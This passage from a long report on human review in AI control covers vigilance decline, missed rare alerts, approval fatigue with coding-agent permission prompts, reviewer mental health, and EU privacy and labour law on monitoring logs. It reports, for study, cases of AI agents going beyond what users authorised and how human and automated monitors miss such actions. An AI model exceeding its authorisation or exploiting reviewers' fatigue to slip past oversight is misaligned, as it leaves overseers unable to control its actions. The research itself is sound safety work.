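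Mackworth, who published the work in 1948, also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, as did telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what changes in the observer. People may become worse at telling a target from a non-target, or they may start to want more evidence before reporting a target. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. Recent studies cited by Hemmerich and colleagues favour the second and third explanations. If those studies are right, a tired reviewer may still notice an odd step in a transcript but no longer think it worth reporting, and more training in what bad behaviour looks like wouldn't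 help much.

The clock test only loosely resembles a reviewer's job, because a double jump lasts only a moment while a transcript stays on the screen. Medical screening is closer to the reviewer's job. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screeners examine complex images that remain in view until they choose to move on.

### Rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Experience doesn't remove this low-prevalence effect, which researchers have also found in trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with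 probe trials*.

In the earlier example of a company with a million sessions a week, software filtering left 500 false alerts and 9 real ones, so about 1.8 per cent of the queue was real. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the real alerts, they would overlook 2.7 in an average week, and the company would stop about six of its ten harmful sessions although its monitor had flagged nine. If they missed 7 per cent, they would overlook 0.6. This is only an illustration, since spotting an object in a picture differs from following an agent's reasoning for five minutes, and nobody has measured the miss rate for transcripts at realistic levels of rarity.

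Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If the same applies to reviewing transcripts, the reviewer's boredom is one cause of the company's missed cases, and making the job less dull would make the company safer.

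### Warnings in hospitals and security teams

Doctors receive a similar stream of mostly unhelpful warnings from prescribing software. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because the doctor may already have considered the risk, so these figures are weak evidence of how often doctors ignored a warning that mattered.

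Of existing jobs, security analysis is probably the most like control review. Security analysts use software that summarises unusual network traffic as alerts, which they investigate one by one. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this as tedious, monotonous work that demands sustained attention, and notes that most of the alerts are false positives. At companies that adopt Anthropic's new safeguards for business customers, analysts can get alerts about AI agents in the same queue.

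### Approving an agent's commands

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command, which makes the user a reviewer who is also trying to get other work done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 per cent. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that "approval fatigue" had appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

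A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 99 commands in 100 are safe, a careful user will approve 99 per cent of commands. Anthropic argues that many users approve commands by reflex, noting that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. But a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which is a much more common reason than danger.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after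 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with the one Mackworth found, but it may partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the timing at random. The company also published the results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users may do better than 13.6 per cent. They would still have to do several times better to match the software.

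The testers also added very little to the automated check. They refused only 6 commands that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have interrupted everyone throughout the session.

The check does less well on real cases. In March Anthropic reported that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised. The company conceded that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, but the experiment suggests that few people remain that careful.

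Anthropic wrote in its February report that its own staff's review of agents' commands "appears to be weak", and that most users let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Their employer publishes long reports on dangerous AI, so awareness of the risk is evidently not enough to keep people reading commands when almost all of them are harmless.

Other users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents working on users' files and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users accept to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

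People who turn off approvals sometimes still oversee the agent in other ways. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of its work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) likewise found that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it when needed review its approval requests less closely. This may be a sensible use of limited attention when a person is watching one agent, but it is harder to do with several.

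### Better evidence, harder work

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they see more of what an AI agent has done. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

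The researchers showed each of 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked them to judge 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. The most elaborate screen contained the same facts as the full log but summarised the combined effect of the agent's steps in one statement.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
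|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Supplying more evidence cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but it doubled the time each decision took and made the work much more demanding. The benefit of organising that evidence is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

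With fuller evidence, a control reviewer would also read more about the engineer and her colleagues. The study couldn't measure that loss of privacy because the volunteers were judging invented cases. Their task was also easier than a control reviewer's in one respect, since half of the requests were bad. Wolfe's participants missed only 7 per cent of targets when targets were that common, yet the volunteers with the simplest screen approved most of the unsafe requests. In many cases they had little chance of catching the problem, because the screen left out information they needed.

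Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested ways of asking people for permission less often. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

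Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. In a second group, an AI model approved the actions it considered safe and sent the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9 per cent. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and blocked only about 40 per cent. This group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, so participants still had to make most of the decisions later. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were shown.

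The second group didn't refuse more than the first, even though seven in ten of their requests deserved a refusal, compared with seven in eighteen for the first group. This counts against the hope that people will be more careful if they see fewer alerts and a larger share of those alerts deserve refusal. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance. Participants also may not have minded some of the overreach. In every group, most were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to.

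### Reviewers over several months

These experiments lasted minutes, whereas Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people over seven months. The participants repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects, completing 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from each person's earliest tenth of reviews to their latest.

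Reviewers may instead have become more approving because the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, but good code needs fewer comments too. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out a general drift towards leniency but does not show whether habituation or better code explains the change.

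Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some real faults in training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

This is the closest known parallel to a control reviewer closing a genuine alert, and it happened at a company with strong reasons to get it right. It doesn't show whether the reviewers were wrong because they were overloaded, had vague criteria, didn't want to delay a training run, or had some other reason. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers dismissed by mistake or how many each person had to judge.

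### Strain and blame

Researchers have measured missed cases much more thoroughly than the strain on reviewers. Hossain and colleagues' workload scores come from sessions of about 20 minutes, and participants in Yan's study spent around two minutes on their decisions, so neither result is much evidence about people who read alerts for a living. Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because reviewers' backlogs were growing, but they didn't ask anyone how the work felt.

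If ordinary, willing participants in these experiments miss 30 per cent of rare targets, a reviewer who misses one has not necessarily been negligent. Threatening reviewers with discipline is also unlikely to work well, since urging Mackworth's observers to concentrate achieved nothing. Threats would add to reviewers' stress and might lead them to escalate every doubtful case to protect themselves. More engineers would then be investigated over innocent actions by their agents.

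Time pressure makes it even harder to justify blaming reviewers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that practitioners supervise agents more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the tool and the time they have. A company that sets the number of alerts per hour therefore helps determine how carefully its reviewers read them.

### Breaks and rotation

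Breaks have the longest record of success. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Short breaks also benefit the reviewer and cost little, so a company has few reasons not to provide them.

Rotation takes this further by moving people to other tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends it for people who oversee agents, and Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how much agent-written code any one person reviews. Neither paper tested its suggestion. Rotation also means more people read their colleagues' sessions. Giving 12 people a few hours of review each week would relieve the monotony, but an engineer might rather have two specialists know about her mistakes than 12 people she works with. Rotating each specialist between review and other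 safety work would avoid that problem.

### Planted test cases

Airports and hospitals add artificial targets as an apparent solution to the rarity of real ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in agents' output to check whether the user catches them. This would measure how well reviewers are doing, since a company otherwise doesn't know how many real cases they miss.

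It is less clear whether planted cases also make people more vigilant. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with common targets and feedback increased detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. In the breast-screening experiment reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having each image screened twice.

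A company would also need to plant many cases to make real ones seem common. In the queue of 500 false and 9 real alerts, it would have to add about 47 a week for one alert in ten to deserve action. That may not be enough, because untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets even at that rate. Reaching one in two would take 491 planted cases a week, or about 41 hours of extra reading at five minutes each. Short bursts, like those Wolfe's group used, would take far less time. For example, a reviewer might start the day with ten old cases, half of them real, and see the right answers before opening the live queue.

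Planted cases also put the reviewer under surveillance, because each one produces a score. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more closely associated with stress when workers received feedback. The company could use the scores only to improve the work, for example by shortening shifts if detection falls after the first hour, and not to rank staff. Without that limit, reviewers would face the same treatment that worries the engineers whose sessions they read.

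### Ranking and reducing alerts

Ranking alerts by how suspicious they look should help, because the alerts reviewers read while still fresh would include a larger share of real cases. But neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested ranking, and it can backfire if reviewers learn that the bottom of the list never contains real cases and stop reading it properly. A company could check this by mixing a few low-ranked alerts into the top of the queue.

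More accurate flagging would leave fewer alerts to rank. After its reviewers made mistakes, Anthropic chose to work on the precision of its flags and tighten the rules for dismissing them. Stricter rules slow down each decision, so reviewers will be better off only if having fewer false flags saves more time than the rules add.

Some companies can also ask users for permission less often. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that let it change files in its workspace but denied it network access by default, permission requests fell by 84 per cent. This protection does not rely on anyone's attention or require showing the session to another person. Sandboxing works less well when a task needs access to something outside the sandbox. In the billing case, the agent had to look up a real payment in the live database to reproduce the fault, so a person or another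 safeguard would still have to control whether it could use the password.

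## Health and working conditions of people who review content

The effect of reading an alert on a reviewer's health depends largely on what the transcript contains. Most research on the subject concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts, pictures and videos flagged by users or software may stay online. Many of them see far worse material than a coding agent's log contains.

### Surveys of moderators

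*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large surveys of content moderators. The researchers recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and encouraged them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the 188 people who completed a ten-question measure of psychological distress, 34.6 per cent had moderate to severe distress. More than half scored above the cut-off between clinical and non-clinical groups.

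People harmed by the job had more reason to answer. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reduced this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. The share with moderate to severe distress was lower, at 24.4 per cent. The figure for the whole company would be about 20 per cent if none of the roughly 40 missing moderators had this level of distress, and about 40 per cent if all of them did. However, staff may have played down their symptoms because the company sent out the survey.

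In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) looked for specific illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a traumatic experience keep returning and leave a person on edge. They surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. In the Seattle area, they also interviewed 19 moderators and 26 people who labelled data or gave technical support and didn't expect to see anything distressing.

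| Group | Over the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire | PTSD diagnosed by interview | Over the depression cut-off on a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| International moderators | 25.9% | No interviews | 48.5% |
| US moderators | 26.3% | 1 of 19 | 42.1% |
| US data labellers and support staff | 15.4% | 0 of 26 | 30.8% |

The gap between the first two columns suggests that questionnaires overstate how many moderators have PTSD. But the interviews covered only 19 moderators, so the one case found is compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter. The interviewers also found a current mood disorder in three of the US moderators and in none of the comparison group.

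None of these studies measured people before they became moderators, so some participants may already have been unwell. The closest to a before-and-after study is *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), which comes from TaskUs, a company that sells moderation services. It followed 311 TaskUs moderators from their first three months in the job. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress, the strain of exposure to other people's trauma, was 21.1 at the start and 21.2 about a year later, on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout got slightly worse.

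This is evidence against the idea that moderation steadily damages most people who do it. But it comes from a company's study of its own staff, all of whom it had screened before hiring and offered a resilience programme. Only 131 of them answered at the last stage, and those who had left because of the work would be missing. A company hiring its first control reviewers could run a better study by surveying them before their first shift and following up with those who leave.

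### What lawsuits add

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US lawsuit in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The case was settled, so no court decided whether the work had caused the injuries. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish case in which a court ruled that a moderator's mental illness was work-related. That ruling is better evidence that the work caused harm, but it concerns only one person.

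Much more severe findings came in December 2024 from Kenya, where former Facebook moderators were suing Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Sama, the outsourcing firm that had employed them. A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants and classed 81 per cent of them as having severe PTSD (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the share of all claimants would be 63 per cent.

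Kanyanya's assessments are stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but the claimants volunteered for them and stood to gain compensation, and their own lawyers filed the results. The timing also makes the cause harder to establish. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said that the moderators had stopped the work about a year before he examined them. Illness after that gap suggests lasting harm, but Sama had made its moderators redundant in the meantime, and losing a job can also cause illness. The 81 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for moderators in general, and even less reliable for people who read AI transcripts.

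The case has moved slowly. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. In April 2026 the employment court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's *Kenya* reported this as a ruling in the moderators' favour, although the court had not yet set a hearing date. The parties returned to court on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in mid-November, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported new calls for compensation.

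The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). One claimant said in April that they had still received no mental health care and that most of the group were getting worse.

Meta argues that Sama, not Meta, hired and dismissed the workers. In August 2026, Kenya's National Assembly passed amendments on who is responsible for outsourced staff. Business groups wanted most of the responsibility to stay with the outsourcing firm, while technology workers wanted it to extend to any company that controls or benefits from their work. The amendments were awaiting the president's assent in late September, according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026).

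### Colleagues, secrecy and care

The surveys suggest that working conditions matter as well as content. Spence and colleagues found that moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than monthly. The link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once they took account of supportive colleagues, feedback on how the work helped users, and guilt about taking breaks. Distressed people may see their colleagues as less supportive, so this doesn't prove that supportive colleagues prevent harm.

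Secrecy could make such support harder to get. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, moderators who had discussed their work with fewer people reported more depression symptoms and, among those who had experienced trauma, more PTSD symptoms. Control reviewers will usually have to keep quiet about what they read. A company could let them talk freely with each other and with a counsellor, which would protect the privacy of people in the transcripts almost as well as complete silence.

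Providing a counsellor isn't always enough. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their employer's wellbeing service were more distressed. Those who used the service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. Contractors may not be able to afford treatment elsewhere. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which applies lessons from moderation to people who test AI systems, describes a moderator without adequate insurance who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

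Contract work can also make it risky to complain. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in April 2026 after Meta ended a major contract. Two months earlier, Swedish media had published accounts by Kenyan workers who reviewed private footage from Meta's smart glasses. According to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*, some staff blamed the layoffs on the people who had talked to journalists, though Sama's management never made that connection. In Barcelona, a contractor laid off 2,062 people in 2025, also after losing its contract with Meta. A union there is suing over what it calls retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

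A company practising AI control has a particular reason to avoid such conditions, because it relies on reviewers to say when the criteria are unclear, the queue is too long or they may have closed a real alert by mistake. Someone who could lose their job with the next contract is less likely to admit any of this.

### Who reads AI transcripts

Most of the people who read control alerts at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the companies' own researchers and security staff. Contractors do much of the other human work on AI conversations, including the quality ratings in OpenAI's Project Lily.

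Those contractors reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. At that rate, they would earn $30,000 in 15 full-time weeks, while nearly four in five of the international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study earned less than that in a year. Despite the higher pay, one reviewer described the job as "very rote" and said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, Tom's Hardware reported. Contradictory guidelines would be a more serious problem in control review, because a reviewer could close a real alert by following one rule and then be blamed under another.

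Anthropic uses contractors on a much larger scale. In August 2026 it disclosed that about 50,000 people had used its human feedback platforms over eleven months, producing some 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors vetted them. They mostly held conversations with the models or rated their answers. This work helped improve the models and did not involve checking agents for sabotage, so the 50,000 figure can't be used to estimate how many control reviewers a company needs.

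The same disclosure describes how Anthropic's staff reviewed suspicious conversations. The company's filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms, so it used an AI model to search for dangerous material afterwards. Excluding conversations by its own teams and deliberate safety tests left 62 flagged transcripts. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

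Security is also a good reason to keep control review in-house. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 someone planning harm could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A few vendor contractors had also exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. Control transcripts can contain working passwords, so sending them to a vendor with weak screening would carry a similar risk. In-house reviewers are likely to have steadier jobs and better access to care than contractors, though they are more likely to know the engineers whose sessions they read.

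### Coding logs and disturbing material

How much of the moderator research applies to AI control depends on what the agents are doing.

| Material | What the reviewer reads | Main strain | Does AI control create this work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | Commands, files and colleagues' discussions | Monotony and responsibility for missing an attack | Yes |
| Sessions of agents that handle email or complaints | Customers' messages, some about illness, violence or self-harm | The same, with some distressing content | Yes, if the company monitors such agents |
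| Misuse alerts | Requests that may involve abuse, self-harm or weapons | Repeated distressing content, and responsibility for missing a threat | No, but the same staff may have to read them |
| Quality review and feedback | Ordinary conversations, some of them intimate | Repetitive work and changing instructions | No |

The data labellers and support staff studied by Gauthier and colleagues are a closer comparison than moderators for people who review coding sessions. None of the 26 had a PTSD diagnosis, which is reassuring, although with such a small sample the true rate could still be around 11 per cent. However, ten drank at hazardous levels, compared with two of the 19 moderators, and half had moderate or worse physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach trouble. Dull work may not be the cause, because some of them dealt with frustrated customers and the researchers collected some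 of the data during the pandemic.

Unlike labellers, control reviewers may have to worry that one mistake could let a dangerous AI escape. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the combination of high demands and little control over one's work to be among the strongest predictors of depressive symptoms. A control reviewer with a long queue, a strict time limit and no say in the criteria would face both. The reviewer's employer can change all three conditions, whereas a moderation company can't stop users from uploading violent videos.

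Reviewers are more likely to see disturbing material as companies give agents work outside programming. If one in 100 of the 500 false alerts a week in the earlier example contained something distressing, such as a customer's account of domestic violence, the one full-time reviewer would read about one such message every working day. Moderators who report daily exposure probably see much more, so their rates of distress would overstate the reviewer's risk. But if the company's agents answered messages for a crisis charity, most alerts might be distressing, and moderators' rates would be a much better guide to the reviewer's risk.

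Some protections for moderators don't work for text. Meta says its moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white, but a reviewer can't judge a written threat without reading it. Showing reviewers a summary first would at least spare them some of the details.

### Review by a customer's own staff

When an AI provider passes alerts to its customers, most of the security analysts who read them will see few disturbing transcripts, which should limit the harm. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators exposed to disturbing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those exposed weekly or monthly. Those exposed weekly or monthly scored about the same as people exposed less often.

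An analyst who expected to investigate stolen passwords may be unprepared to read a conversation about suicide or a planned attack. She may be the only person at her company who reads such material, with no colleagues who know what it is like. Anthropic's alerts list the category of harm, so a company could warn her before she opens the transcript, or send it to someone who has agreed to read that kind of material.

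Transferring alert review from an AI provider to its customers divides responsibility for working conditions. The provider decides what its monitor flags, which affects how many alerts arrive and how many are false. The customer decides how many people read them, how long they have and what care they get. If the provider makes its monitor more sensitive, the customer's analysts get more work, but they can complain only to their employer, which doesn't control the monitor. Customers could use their contracts to require providers to publish false positive rates, give notice before changing the monitor's sensitivity and accept complaints directly from analysts.

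## What data protection and labour law require of monitoring

In the European Union, employers must give their reviewers decent working conditions regardless of the contract with the AI provider. A 1989 directive on health and safety requires them to assess the risks of a job and adapt it to the worker. They must particularly try to relieve monotonous work and work at a fixed pace, and alert review can easily be both. A 1990 directive on screen work prohibits software that secretly checks how much or how well people work, so a company that plants test cases in a reviewer's queue should at least tell her it does so.

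The law on the people in the transcripts is more detailed. Most of it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers any information about an identifiable person. In the billing case, that includes information about the colleague and the customer, although neither used the agent.

### The GDPR at work

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A related rule bars it from reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. An employer that collected transcripts to catch misbehaving AI agents would therefore need a new justification for using them to decide who gets a bonus.

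The company also needs a legal basis for holding the data. Employees' consent is seldom valid, because few feel free to refuse their employer. Most companies would rely on legitimate interest instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains this basis in *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024). The company must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

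An employee can object to such processing because of her particular situation, and the company then has to stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Employees in Europe therefore have some right to an opt-out like the one Anthropic offered some of its staff, though a company could argue that preventing serious harm by an AI is a compelling ground.

A company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people whose data is processed, and set out how the company will reduce those risks. Where appropriate, the company must also ask those people or their representatives for their views. Regulators treat systematic monitoring, large scale, new technology and employees' dependence on their employer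 as signs of high risk, and a monitor that reads every coding session involves all four.

The GDPR also lets each country add its own rules for employment. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A company there would therefore have to negotiate over a log that could be used to monitor staff, even if the log exists only to check the AI.

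### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The best-known European ruling on reading employees' messages concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer who worked in sales. His employer dismissed him in 2007 after monitoring a Yahoo Messenger account he had set up to help clients. According to the American Society of International Law, the company had found personal conversations with his brother and fiancée.

In a final judgment, the European Court of Human Rights found by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated an employee's right to respect for his private life and correspondence (*Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017). The employee, Bărbulescu, knew that the company banned private use of its computers, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

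The judgment lists six matters that national courts should examine in such cases.

| Factor | What it would mean for a control log |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice beforehand? | Staff should know that software reads their agent sessions and that people may read some of them |
| How far did the monitoring go, and how many people saw the results? | Complete transcripts count against the company, and a small review team counts in its favour |
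| Did the employer have good reasons, and weightier ones for reading content? | The company has to explain why a list of the agent's commands isn't enough |
| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | The company should consider sandboxes, summaries and masking |
| What were the consequences for the employee? | A closed alert does her little harm, whereas a disciplinary case may do a lot |
| Did the employee have adequate safeguards? | Reviewers shouldn't open content unless staff know in advance that this can happen |

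An engineer whose alert a reviewer closes in six minutes has a much weaker complaint than Bărbulescu, who lost his job. Her case would resemble his if the company disciplined her over something personal in the transcript after telling her only that it monitors its systems.

The ruling gives employees less practical protection than the list suggests. The Convention binds states, so an employee has to persuade a national court to apply these factors to her employer. Bărbulescu waited ten years for the judgment, which found that Romania had violated his rights but awarded him no money for distress.

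### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Regulators can act sooner and impose fines. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, mainly for monitoring warehouse workers too closely through their handheld scanners. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), the CNIL accepts that Amazon needed precise information to run its warehouses safely, but objects to three indicators, which tracked items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, pauses of ten minutes or more, and shorter pauses. In the CNIL's view, workers might have to justify every interruption, which put them under continuous pressure.

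The CNIL also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's detailed figures for 31 days. It said that supervisors could coach workers using live data and a selection of totals, and that weekly totals would be enough for appraisals and training.

Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court found all three indicators lawful. The measure of fast scanning applied to only one kind of task and was meant to find storage errors. The indicator for long pauses ignored pauses under ten minutes, and the one for shorter pauses covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court upheld the finding on data retention and called the breach serious negligence. Even the reduced fine is the 37th largest of 3,050 listed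 in Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE*.

The appeal ruling is fairly good news for AI control, because a monitor that flags a session only when an agent does something suspicious resembles the narrow indicators the court allowed. But a company that keeps every transcript in case it becomes useful has the same problem as Amazon.

Amazon lost on this point because it couldn't show why it needed each indicator for 31 days, but the court didn't make 31 days a limit. Anthropic's 30-day rule for customers' prompts could face a similar challenge, since the company never argued for that length. Anthropic would have a weightier purpose than Amazon's, but it would still need evidence about how long attacks take to unfold.

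The CNIL also pursues employers that aren't multinationals. In 2025 it sanctioned 16 organisations over video surveillance of employees, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). It treats permanent filming of staff as unlawful except in exceptional circumstances, such as a specific security problem. A control log is less intrusive than a camera over an employee's desk because it records her only while she uses an agent, though some engineers now do so for most of the day.

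### Six months of logs under the AI Act

By contrast, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system, which the Act calls deployers, to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

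Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the work. This wording remains in the July 2026 consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The duty is mainly meant to protect people affected by the AI, but it could also help reviewers. A reviewer given 65 seconds per alert could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support.

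None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Systems used in employment fall under the 2027 date.

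Even then, most control monitors will probably be outside these rules, because the Act's high-risk list doesn't include ordinary coding agents or software that only checks what they did. The list does include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so a company that began rating engineers with its control monitor would bring the monitor within the rules. If the company had bought the monitor from someone else for another purpose, it would also take on the much heavier duties of a provider.

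Where the Act does apply, for instance to an agent that screens job applicants, the company must keep logs for about six times the retention period that got Amazon into trouble. *EU digital laws*, a comparison of the EU's technology laws, warns that such logs can contain personal data and make it harder for people to have their data corrected or erased.

The Act resolves part of the conflict, because its six-month minimum retention period applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. In *EU AI Act Decoded*, the law firm Steptoe interprets this as allowing a different period where another law sets one. But the GDPR sets no fixed period, so a company still has to judge how long retention is necessary. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that regulators could adopt joint guidelines on the two laws by the end of the year.

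A practical solution is for the company to keep the time of each action, the tool the agent used, any alert and the reviewer's decision for six months, and to delete prompts and file contents much sooner. This works less well for AI control than for most logging. In the billing case, for example, the remaining record would leave out the comment that cleared the agent.

### Contractors and coded names

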